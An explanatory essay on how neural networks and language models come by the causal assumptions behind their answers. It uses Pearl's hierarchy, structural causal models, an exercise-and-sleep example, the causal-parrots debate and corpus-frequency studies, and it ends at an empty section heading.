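# Where the causal assumptions behind a neural network's answers come from: training data, architecture, learned weights or the prompt

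## Why does a causal answer need an assumption, and where could a neural network keep one?

Causal inference is the study of what follows from acting on the world, such as what happens to patients who receive a drug or to prices after a tax. Recorded data show which things occur together, but things can occur together for several reasons, so researchers add assumptions to reach causal conclusions. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three formal frameworks for the subject, includes this need in its definition of the field: studying interventions takes assumptions beyond those that suffice for describing associations.

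Neural networks now answer causal questions. Language models answer in prose, while other networks take in a table of numbers and return an estimated effect. If such answers are reliably right, they must rely on some causal assumption, a claim about what affects what, or about how the data arose, that the observed data do not themselves establish. That assumption might come from the training data, the network's architecture, its learned weights, or what the user supplies with the question.

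### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three layers, which *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates with diet and body mass index. An observational question is about association, such as how likely a given body mass index is among people who follow diet x of their own accord. An interventional question is about people whom someone else has assigned to diet x. A counterfactual question is about what body mass index people who would naturally follow another diet would have had on diet x. The observational probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x, and the interventional probability P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set X to x.

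A structural causal model (SCM) gives all three kinds of question an exact meaning. It has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and some random noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a procedure for answering each kind. For an observational probability, we draw the noise, run the equations and count how often the event occurs. For do(X=x), we replace the equation for X with the constant x, leave the other equations and the noise unchanged, and run the model again. For a counterfactual about a particular case, we keep only the draws of noise that reproduce what happened in that case and run the altered equations on those.

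A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so it shows which variables enter each equation but not the form of the equations. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them correlate even when neither affects the other.

### One table of data, three causal models

Let X stand for whether a person exercises regularly and Y for whether that person sleeps well, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a survey covers so many people that sampling error no longer matters, and gives these proportions:

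| | Y=1 (sleeps well) | Y=0 (sleeps badly) |
|---|---|---|
| X=1 (exercises) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X=0 (does not) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Half the population exercises and half sleeps well. Among those who exercise, 0.4/0.5 = 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of those who don't exercise. What proportion would sleep well if everybody exercised?

At least three SCMs fit the table exactly.

In model A, exercise affects sleep. X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X except that noise flips the copy 20% of the time. Each of the two cells where X and Y agree therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and each of the other two has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

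In model B, sleep affects exercise because rested people have the energy for it. Y is now the coin toss, X is a copy of Y that is flipped 20% of the time, and the arithmetic is the same with X and Y swapped.

In model C, neither affects the other. A hidden variable W, say an undemanding job, is a fair coin toss, and X and Y each copy W, with separate noise that flips each copy about 11.3% of the time. X and Y then agree when neither copy flips or both do, which happens 80% of the time, and the table comes out as before. (The odd figure is the solution of 2q(1−q) = 0.2.)

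The intervention do(X=1) sets X to 1 for everyone. In model A, the equation for Y still takes X as its input, so 80% sleep well. In model B, the intervention deletes the equation that made X depend on Y. Y is still a coin toss, so 50% sleep well. In model C, the intervention cuts the link from W to X but leaves the link from W to Y intact, so 50% sleep well here too.

| Model | What affects what | Chance that Y=1 after do(X=1) | Chance that X=1 after do(Y=1) |
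|---|---|---|---|
| A | X affects Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | Y affects X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | hidden W affects both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bareinboim and colleagues derive the two general rules behind these numbers. If X affects Y and nothing confounds them, setting X gives the same result as observing it, so P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X). If X has no effect on Y, setting X doesn't change Y, so P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y). Which rule applies depends on which variable enters which equation, and the survey table doesn't show that.

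The table does rule out some answers. It limits P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) to between 0.4 and 0.9, by an inequality that holds in every SCM and that *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses in its proofs. The half of the population that already exercises would see no change, and it contributes 0.4. The other half could contribute anything from 0, if exercise made all of them sleep badly, to 0.5, if it made all of them sleep well. Models that combine a real effect with a hidden confounder can produce every value in this range.

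This ambiguity can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. Doctors in the example prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, who tend to survive anyway.

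Settling on model A would still leave counterfactual questions open. In model A as written, a woman who exercises and sleeps well would certainly have slept badly had she not exercised. Her sleep matched her exercise, so her noise did not flip the copy, and without exercise the copy would have been 0. But the equation for Y could instead make 60% of people sleep well exactly when they exercise, 20% sleep well regardless and 20% sleep badly regardless. The survey table and the outcome of every possible experiment on X or Y would stay the same, yet only three quarters (0.6/0.8) of the people who exercise and sleep well would have slept badly without exercise. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme pair of models for a patient who took a treatment and died. In one the patient would certainly have survived without it, and in the other the patient would certainly have died anyway, though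 no survey or trial could distinguish the two models.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that examples like this one are common, because a higher layer of the hierarchy almost never collapses to a lower one. A higher layer collapses when every SCM that has the same variables as the true SCM and matches it on all lower-layer questions also matches it on all higher-layer questions. Lower-layer data are then enough to answer every higher-layer question.

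"Almost never" has a technical meaning here. Bareinboim and colleagues place SCMs in a geometric space, with one point for each complete set of counterfactual probabilities. They prove that the points where any collapse occurs have zero volume, just as a line drawn on a square has zero area. An SCM drawn at random from this space, using any smooth probability distribution, therefore has probability 0 of being at one of those points. Exceptions still exist. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y copies X without noise, experiments determine every counterfactual.

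But such exceptions exist only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has none, because for every true SCM there is another that matches all its observational probabilities and differs on some intervention. The proof shows how to construct this second SCM. If the data contain any dependence, a single hidden variable drives everything, much as W does in model C. If the variables are all independent, the second SCM has an added effect that ordinary observation never triggers. A lack of correlation is therefore no safer a guide to causal effects than a correlation is. In one of the chapter's examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

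A particular system could well sit in the zero-volume set, since mechanisms in nature may not be drawn from a smooth distribution. But anyone who relies on being in this exceptional case is still making an assumption, though a different one. Ibeling and Icard prove a topological version of the theorem for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. It implies that no hypothesis that would justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observational and experimental data can itself be verified statistically, even with unlimited ideal experiments and a known order of the variables in time.

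Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that the flexibility of neural networks does not remove the need for a causal assumption. Networks can approximate any function, and for every SCM there is a network-based model that reproduces its answers at all three layers. But training on observational data selects only for agreement at the observational layer, and many networks with different interventional answers agree there equally well, so the data don't determine which network is right.

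*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of SCMs over n variables in which a description of fixed length can cover the answers to all observational questions, while the answers to all interventional questions need a number of bits that grows with the square of n. Even infinite observational data would not close that gap. The family is designed as a worst case, so the result doesn't establish how large the gap is for exercise and sleep, or for medicine.

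### What assumptions and experiments add

Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem does not mean causal inference is impossible in general. Much of the field consists of working out which assumptions make which causal questions answerable. A causal quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Given the survey table and the graph of model A, which has no confounder, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is identifiable and equals 0.8. Given the same table and the graph of B or C, it is also identifiable but equals 0.5.

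Measuring more variables can help as well, once someone assumes what role they play. If the survey had recorded W, and W were the only common cause, an analyst could work out the effect separately for each value of W and average:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_w P(Y=1 | X=1, W=w) P(W=w) = 0.887 × 0.5 + 0.113 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This sort of calculation always succeeds when the graph is known and there are no hidden confounders. With hidden confounders, it sometimes fails even if the graph is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues give two SCMs in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The two have the same graph and the same observational data, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

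Another option is to make assumptions about the form of the equations. Ibeling and Icard note that if the variables are continuous, the equations linear, the noise non-Gaussian and hidden confounders absent, then observational data alone are enough to identify the whole model. This doesn't help with a two-by-two table, where the variables are binary. Faithfulness, the assumption that independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection rather than two effects that happen to cancel, doesn't help either. It often recovers part of a larger graph, but models A and B both imply only that X and Y are dependent, so the data can't distinguish them.

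Interventional data replace an assumption about the graph with a smaller one about where the data came from. If we assign exercise at random and 80% of the exercisers sleep well, we can rule out models B and C. If 50% do, B and C both remain possible, and telling them apart takes a second experiment that manipulates sleep. Now suppose model A is true and a trial assigns half its participants to exercise. The trial's results would fill the same table as the survey: 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4. Nothing in the four numbers marks them as experimental. Adding the statement "this table comes from a randomised trial" turns them into an answer of 0.8. That statement is a causal assumption in the sense used here, a claim about how the data arose.

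Causal assumptions are not enough without data, either. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states that interventional answers are undetermined if either the causal assumptions or the observational distribution is missing. Someone who is sure of model A but believes that 60% of exercisers sleep well will answer 0.6. This matters for diagnosing a network, because a wrong causal answer may come from wrong assumptions about what affects what, or from correct assumptions combined with bad statistics.

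### Four places in a neural network

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, receives a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words or, in some networks for numerical data, rows of a table. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the sequence. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines how attention combines this information. Training usually starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token of a training text, a loss function scores the prediction, and an optimiser shifts every weight slightly in a direction that would have improved the score. These steps repeat a huge number of times. Developers of language models then usually train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. They freeze the weights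 before putting the model to use. Given a prompt, the network uses the frozen weights to compute probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The prompt affects the computation but does not change the weights.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups methods for explaining a network's output by whether they trace it to features of the input, items in the training data, or components inside the model. Adding the network's fixed architecture gives four places where a causal assumption could be.

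The training data are everything the developers use to adjust the weights, including documents, simulated tables, example answers and ratings. They could contain model A because they include the results of an exercise trial, or because someone wrote the simulator to generate X first and then Y from X. Text can also state directly that exercise improves sleep. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this possibility a "loop hole" in the theorem.

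The architecture is the network's layers, connections and operations before training. A designer who wants model A can build a sub-network that computes Y from X and include no path from Y to X. Neural causal models are built this way, with connections that follow a chosen causal graph.

The weights are the numbers a network learns in training. If they hold model A, the network can answer 0.8 from only the table and the names of the two variables, without being told which affects which.

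The prompt is everything the network receives when it answers, including instructions, documents, data and tool output. The sentence "Assume that exercise affects sleep and that nothing affects both" puts model A in the prompt, and so does a statement that the participants were assigned to exercise at random.

### Origin, storage and use

"Where does the assumption come from?" can mean where the assumption originated, where it is stored when the network answers, or what makes the network apply it to this particular answer. A good deal of disagreement about language models seems to come from confusing these three meanings.

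Suppose a language model has trained on a thousand articles reporting that exercise improves sleep. A user pastes in the survey table and asks what would happen if everyone exercised, and the model answers 0.8. The assumption behind that answer came from the articles, which may have taken it from a trial. The model can't consult the articles when the user asks, so if the assumption is stored anywhere, it is in the weights. The words "exercise" and "sleep" in the prompt lead the model to use it. If the user had labelled the columns X and Y, the same weights might not have helped. The assumption can therefore be attributed to the training data, the weights or the prompt, depending on whether the question is where it originated, where it is stored or what brings it into use.

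A specific causal assumption and the general ability to use it can be stored in different places. When the user writes that the table comes from a randomised trial, that assumption originates in the prompt and stays there. But for the network to answer 0.8 for the right reason, its weights must already implement the rule that, under random assignment, the probability of an outcome if everyone were given a treatment equals the probability observed among those who received it. The weights acquired that rule in training.

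Weights also differ from the other three candidates because training produces them. The data, architecture, starting weights and optimiser jointly determine the result, so asking whether an assumption is in the data or in the weights means choosing between a cause and its effect. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used three optimisers to train small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one version after another. Starting from identical weights, the networks trained with the Shampoo optimiser developed more compact internal representations and forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with the other two. The experiment did not involve causal questions, but where models A, B and C fit the data equally well, the choice of optimiser could in principle tip a network towards one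 of them.

Architecture and starting weights appear to be partly interchangeable as places to store an assumption. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested this for inductive biases in general, meaning whatever apart from the data steers a network towards one solution over another. They trained 430 models of four architectures, including transformers. In one task, the networks had to learn a new concept (such as "red and striped") from ten labelled examples. With random starting weights, average accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects came as images or as strings of bits. The team then gave each architecture starting weights tuned on thousands of batches of similar tasks. The differences between architectures nearly disappeared,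 with accuracy ranging from 93.5% to 94.7% after a single step.

They did not do so everywhere. On a modular arithmetic task, with images as input and twenty examples, the error of the tuned transformers was about seven times that of a tuned older design, the LSTM, even on the kind of problem they had practised. And every architecture did badly on problems far from its practice tasks. Still, the concept-learning result is a warning against inferring location from behaviour: very different designs can show the same bias once their weights supply it. (Those weights got it from the practice tasks, so by origin it was a matter of data all along.)

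### Changing one factor at a time

We can test where a network keeps a causal assumption by changing one factor, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes. This test is an intervention on the network's history or input, so the difference between observing and intervening applies here too.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) makes that explicit for training data. It treats model-building as a causal graph in which a small random machine generates an artificial language, the language yields a dataset, training on the dataset yields a model, and the model's performance depends on both the model and the machine. Selecting datasets that happen to have some property also selects the machines that tend to produce it, and those machines affect performance directly. To measure the property's own effect, one can instead alter the generating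 process so that its datasets have the property, without changing the mix of machines. Crediting the difference between two companies' language models to their training data has the same problem as selecting datasets, because the models also differ in architecture, optimiser and much else.

"Hold the others fixed" can't always be taken literally, because changing the training data also changes the learned weights. To test the data, researchers can train two networks with the same architecture, optimiser and starting weights on corpora that differ only in the causal claim, and let the final weights differ. To test the architecture, they can change it and train on the same data. To test the weights, they have to alter them, or the internal activity they produce, directly in a trained network. The prompt is the easiest to test, because changing it leaves the weights as they are.

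The change should also affect only the causal assumption. In the running example, that means keeping the 0.4 and 0.1 entries fixed and changing only the network's information about how exercise and sleep are causally related. If the proportions change too, a new answer might reflect the new statistics.

A single answer of 0.8 is weak evidence in any of these tests, because 0.8 is also the conditional probability P(Y=1 | X=1). A network that makes no causal assumption, and treats "if everyone exercised" as "among those who exercise", answers 0.8 every time. This is correct under model A but wrong under B and C, where the correct answer is 0.5. The informative result is therefore a switch between 0.8 and 0.5 as the assumption changes.

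If the answer doesn't switch when one factor is changed, the result is harder to interpret. The factor may play no part, or the assumption may be present both in the weights, learned from all those articles, and in the prompt, so that removing either copy leaves the other to produce the same answer. Changing both together can distinguish these cases, but it takes more runs, and each run that changes the training data requires training another model.

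## Can ordinary text supply causal assumptions?

The survey of exercise and sleep cannot distinguish between models A, B and C, but articles about exercise and sleep could. A language model trained on such articles only observes text and runs no experiments. Even so, the sentence "exercise improves sleep" gives it an arrow of the causal graph, and a report of a randomised trial gives it interventional data and an account of how those data were produced.

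This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text contains the causal assumption as well as the data. But it is still an assumption, and a language model that learns it from text relies on the authors being right about what affects what. Suppose nobody has ever run a trial, model B is true, and every author believes model A. The articles would read just as they would if A were true, and reading more of them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

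### Pearl's revised view

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Judea Pearl and the science journalist Dana Mackenzie argued that machine learning could not get beyond observational questions, the first level of their three-level "ladder of causation". In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview in Amstat News, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his assessment. Pearl said he'd had to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He had overlooked the possibility that the training text would contain causal information, which a program can cite without access to the underlying data. The restrictions of the ladder no longer hold, he said, because "text may contain information on levels two and three".

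Pearl's example was a puzzle from the book. A captain signals two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? ChatGPT first said that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would have died anyway, because the second rifleman would have fired on the same signal. Pearl gave this answer an A+.

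The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pearl had apparently put the causal assumptions in the prompt. ChatGPT's winning answer opens with "Given the additional information" and then states that each soldier always fires on the signal and that either shot is enough to kill. Those are the equations of an SCM. ChatGPT may have learned from its training text how to work through such a case or, since the puzzle comes from a popular book, the solution itself.

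Pearl also cautioned that ChatGPT "doesn't have a causal model itself", meaning a structure into which it can fit new knowledge. He said that a user who asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same causal structure as the firing squad, would have to prompt it again from scratch. He described no test of this. Having to start again is also weak evidence about whether the weights contain a causal model. The weights stay frozen between conversations, so what Pearl explained about riflemen would not carry over to a new chat either way.

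Pearl has kept to this position since. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a January episode of the podcast Making Sense with Sam Harris, he said that language models summarise world models that people have written and do not discover them from data. With hospital treatments, for example, the input is doctors' interpretations of the data, and the doctors already had a model of the disease. Harris asked whether one could put in the data as well. Pearl replied that correlations alone still don't yield causes, the same problem as with the survey table. In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he called language models "a great surprise" but doubted that the technique would lead to general intelligence. According to a Chinese report on that interview, 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), he attributed a considerable part of their causal-sounding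 answers, though not necessarily all, to human knowledge, explanations and reasoning in the training data.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues take a stricter view, turning the loophole into a definition and a conjecture. They start from two ways to learn that altitude affects temperature: measuring both in many places and inferring the relationship from the data, or reading the Wikipedia article. The same physical fact underlies both methods, but only the first requires causal inference.

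"Causal Parrots" defines a meta SCM in terms of two structural causal models (SCMs), M₁ and M₂. M₂ is meta with respect to M₁ if you can answer interventional questions about M₁ from the observational distribution of M₂. Roughly, M₁ describes some part of the world and M₂ describes the process that produces statements about it.

Their illustration is a correlation of 0.791 between how much chocolate a country eats per head and how many Nobel laureates it has per 10 million people. They assume that national wealth drives both and that chocolate wins no prizes. In a simplified version, wealth Z is a fair coin toss. Chocolate consumption X is high when Z and a second coin both come up heads, and the number of laureates Y is high when Z and a third coin do. So Y is high in a quarter of countries. If we forced every country to eat a lot of chocolate, Y would still be high in a quarter of them.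 (Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate by choice, Z must have come up heads, so Y is high in half. A model that confuses observing with intervening would answer 1/2.)

The model above is M₁. M₂ has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of M₁, written as a grid of zeros and ones with a 1 for the arrow from Z to X and another for the arrow from Z to Y. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from X to Y, and can conclude that P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1). W doesn't give the value of P(Y=1), which is 1/4 and has to come from data about laureates. With that figure, they can answer an interventional question about chocolate from observation alone.

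W is also always correct in this example, whereas text on the internet is sometimes wrong. Zečević and colleagues point out that a model that gets its knowledge from statements will pick up false ones too, and they think this explains why language models get some causal questions right and others wrong.

"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and giving that fact as the answer minimises the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot". The paper calls the conjecture "correlation of causal facts". For example, the question "Does altitude affect temperature?" and the statement "Higher altitude means lower temperature" tend to appear together in text. Neither sentence causes the other, but physical reality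 leads people to write both, and a language model learns the resulting correlation as it would any other.

According to Zečević and colleagues, a proof would require identifying the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers by the measure used in training, and showing that language models give those answers. They judge the first two steps infeasible, or at least "fiendishly difficult", and test only the third.

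The tests, which are now dated, began with GPT-3, Luminous (from the German company Aleph Alpha) and Meta's OPT, and added GPT-4 when it came out. One set of 36 questions covered everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table if a ball rolls off it. Another 20 questions were chains of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" These had up to ten links, and their letters were sometimes scrambled. A further 15 questions used words instead of letters.

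| Model | Everyday physics | Chains of letters | Chains of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 33% |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 47% |
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | 87% |

Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the letter chains to 100%. Luminous and OPT also improved, but largely by answering "yes" to nearly every question, which scores 75% on that test. GPT-4's first two results are less reliable because it may have seen the questions in training, as an earlier version of them was already online.

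The team also gave the models only the names of variables from six published causal graphs and asked about every pair in five wordings. The resulting graphs were noisy, and GPT-3's could change markedly with the wording. In another experiment, the team used a lookup system instead of the models' own answers. They used an OpenAI model to convert about 16,500 cause-and-effect pairs from a public database into lists of numbers, then answered each new question by finding the nearest stored statement. This worked well where the database held the fact, as with smoking and cancer, and unreliably where they could find no matching fact. The hand-built system behaves like a parrot, repeating stored statements, but that doesn't establish that a language model works the same way.

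A larger difficulty with the conjecture is that the part Zečević and colleagues tested can't separate reciting from reasoning, because a model that worked out causal answers for itself would also give correct ones. Wrong answers don't count against the conjecture either, since they read these as signs of an "underwhelming" parrot that failed to memorise the answers. The conjecture needs a different kind of test, with questions whose answers could not have been in the training text.

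Six of the paper's 15 word chains used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six right with a plain prompt, while GPT-4 got all six. The test included unconnected chains, so answering "yes" each time would not have worked. Presumably no web page had discussed what a Quab causes. The links came from the prompt, and GPT-4 added the rule for joining them. That rule was no doubt in the training text, but applying a general rule to things nobody has written about is much more than reciting a fact.

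### Learning to experiment by reading

A fact's presence in the training text doesn't show that the model only recites it, because text also contains rules and accounts of how people found things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist, and run successful new experiments, only by reading a textbook of past ones.

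In a simulated test, each episode had five variables and a newly sampled causal graph. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a target variable and made the intervention that would raise that variable most. A transformer-based network learned to predict the expert's next action from recordings, without taking any actions itself during training.

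In every recording the network trained on, one variable, D, had no direct or indirect effect on another, E. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E. A network that had only stored causal facts from its training data would not have changed D when asked to raise E. The trained network, now allowed to act, discovered the new link through experiments and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than any of four shortcuts, two of which relied on correlations. It needed the experiments because observing the variables without setting them was not enough.

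The claim "D affects E" can't have come from the training data, which contradicted it throughout. The network learned it from its own experiments during the test, using a procedure for discovering such effects that it had learned from the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues then made the task harder by using ten variables, of which only five mattered in a given episode, and giving the network a cue that showed which five. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that had never occurred in training.

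These results depend on the distinction between "passive", which describes the learner, and "observational", which describes how the data arose. Someone who reads about a trial instead of running it learns passively, but the trial's results are still experimental. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Much of the internet consists of people reporting what they did and what happened next, in scientific papers or in accounts of fixing a bug. The learner still has to know which events were interventions. The recordings in the simulation marked every intervention, but an article about a trial may not mention that treatments were assigned at random.

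Another of their experiments is closer to the exercise example. A network earned a reward for picking an object that was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. While it learned to choose, it also had to predict a short explanation of the result. Some networks got explanations about shape, such as "uniquely square", and others got explanations about texture. Each network then had to choose between objects that were unique in only one respect. Networks trained with shape explanations tended to pick the object with the unique shape, and those trained with texture explanations tended to pick the one with the unique texture. The objects and rewards were equally ambiguous for all the networks, and only the explanations differed. It is as if two networks had studied the same survey table, one with the caption "because they exercise" and the other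 with "because they are rested", and then acted differently. The experiment involved no causal interventions, as the team acknowledges, but it does show that text can resolve an ambiguity in the rest of the data.

Finally, the team tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights and no training beyond predicting text. The prompt described four games in which the player experimented to find out which property of an object mattered. The answer in these games was always one of two properties. Chinchilla then played a game in which the answer was a third property. It could find and use the new answer, but only when the prompt included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Its success was therefore partly due to the prompt, which the team had selected for good performance on the two familiar properties.

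These experiments used graphs with a handful of variables and no feedback loops, a nearly perfect expert and an unlimited supply of recordings. Lampinen and colleagues themselves expect active learners to end up with more robust strategies. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) tested how well adults and more recent language models could work out which objects set off a machine, sometimes singly and sometimes only in combination. Some of the best models came near human accuracy, though they often chose their tests less efficiently. These results don't show how much text contributed, because developers now train models in many other ways too.

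A procedure for experimenting also helps only when the model can experiment. If a user pastes in the survey table and asks what would happen if everyone exercised, the model can't assign anyone to exercise. It has to rely on what its training data contained about exercise and sleep, and for that sort of question the parrot account may be largely right.

### Can variety replace an assumption?

The philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch offers a rival account in *Nothing New Under the Sun*. He argues that, apart from design choices such as the number of layers, language models get everything by induction from examples, which works by finding what makes a difference. The design choices frame the process of inference but involve no hypotheses about language. In his view, the models neither recite assumptions about their subject nor start from them.

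The method of difference tests whether a factor matters by changing it while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the outcome changes. In a language model's training, the factors are the words so far and the outcome is the next word. Pietsch gives the example of sentences such as "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Replacing "German" with "French" changes the last word to "chien", but replacing "word" with "token" leaves it as "Hund". A network that ignores the first change, or reacts to the second, will predict some of these sentences badly, so training adjusts its weights to make predictions depend on the words that matter. This takes variety more than repetition, because if two words always changed together, the network could not learn which of them mattered. Pietsch notes that developers generally delete duplicate sentences and look for text from as many contexts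 as possible.

Even if that is right, variety alone does not make causal assumptions unnecessary. We still have to assume what Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition, which requires the cases we compare to agree in every other circumstance that could be relevant. For word prediction, this condition often holds closely enough, because most of the relevant circumstances are in the text. Pietsch takes the success of language models as after-the-fact support for the condition.

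The data on exercise and sleep don't meet this condition under model C, because people who exercise and people who don't also differ in their jobs. Surveying more people in more countries won't help if jobs still affect both habits. Recording jobs would meet the condition only if exercise and sleep had no other common cause, which is itself a causal assumption. Pietsch remarks that "we usually have robust intuitions" about which circumstances might be relevant, but those intuitions are causal knowledge from outside the data. The method can also find the direction of an effect in the light switch example because somebody flips the switch. A survey involves no such intervention, so the method can't distinguish model A from model B.

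Variety in text can still teach a network something useful. If thousands of articles on different topics say that a treatment "improves" an outcome when they describe random assignment, but that the two "are associated" when they describe a survey, a network can learn a sound rule of causal inference by comparing words. It could then apply the rule to a treatment that its training text never mentioned. But it would learn the rule only because the writers followed it. If they had written "improves" after every correlation, the same training on equally varied text would have taught the network to do that.

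The mathematics of training leads to the same place. Pietsch considers N passages that share the same relevant context, in which a given word comes next in a fraction y of cases. If the network gives that word probability x, its total loss is

−N y ln x − N (1−y) ln(1−x),

which is smallest when x = y. The network does best by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 70% of passages explaining why exercise and sleep go together credit the exercise, and 30% credit the sleep. Training on next-word prediction then pushes the network towards probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and it would do so whether A, B or C were true. The second step in the proof that Zečević and colleagues wanted, that true causal facts are the best answers by the measure used in training, therefore depends on how often the authors got it right.

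## Do language models' causal answers follow what their training text said?

If a language model takes its causal assumptions from text, its answers should vary with which causal claims the text contains and how often they appear. This is hard to check for the best-known models because their developers keep the training data private. Researchers have mostly studied smaller models with public training text, added text of their own, or looked for signs that the test questions were in a closed model's training data.

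An early study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) by Emre Kıcıman and co-authors, found that GPT-4 outperformed existing methods on several causal tasks. One task was to say which of two variables affects the other, using the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a standard collection for testing statistical methods. Those methods use measurements of the variables, but GPT-4 needed only their names. Kıcıman and co-authors also tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the collection. Given part of the data table, it could fill in 61% of the rest, according to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (2024) by Feng, Qu and colleagues.

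GPT-4 had very probably seen the Tübingen pairs in training, but it may not have needed them. Anyone who knows that altitude affects temperature can answer the question about that pair without having seen the dataset.

### Counting causal claims

Feng and colleagues studied two models whose training text can be searched, OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1. They counted how often phrases such as "smoking causes lung cancer" occurred in each model's corpus. They then asked the models "Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?" about relations from two large databases and six published causal graphs.

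OLMo's corpus contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across both corpora, correct causal claims were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. For everyday relations like these, a model that repeated whichever claim was more common in its training text would usually be right.

The models were also right more often about relations that appeared more often in the training text. Feng and colleagues grouped the relations by frequency and compared the groups' average accuracy. For OLMo on the six graphs, the correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.85. For BLOOM on one of the databases it was only 0.01, although the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences, was 0.69. These correlations use group averages, which hide the variation within each group, so they don't measure how well frequency would predict whether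 a single answer is right.

The counts are rough too. An exact search misses every paraphrase. A looser search, for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order, picked up a passage that lists smoking among "the causes of lung cancer" and counted it as a claim that lung cancer causes smoking. Searching by meaning didn't help, because the software rated that claim and its reverse as 99% similar.

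A bigger problem is that frequent relations differ from rare ones in other ways. People write a lot about smoking and lung cancer, so the corpus also has more about tar, warning labels and lung clinics. A model might get the answer from these related texts even if nobody had written the exact phrase "smoking causes lung cancer". The topic's popularity could therefore be a confounder, like the undemanding job in model C.

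Feng and colleagues dealt with this by inventing 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of each relation into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. OLMo's accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. In a second experiment, each correct statement appeared 1,000 times, and they inserted as many as 1,000 statements that reversed or denied it. OLMo then tended to affirm the correct relation less often. Because the researchers set the frequency themselves, the fame of the topic can't explain the result, though the size of these effects is uncertain with only four frequency levels.

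Even for a frequently repeated claim, a model's answer can change with the context in the prompt. In another test, the team added short scenarios to the questions. For example, "Rain causes flooding" is more plausible in a monsoon with poor drainage than in light rain with good drains. On one set of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 69% of the time without a scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one. GPT-4o had also written the scenarios, but the other five models' answers shifted in the same directions.

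### Seen and unseen sentences

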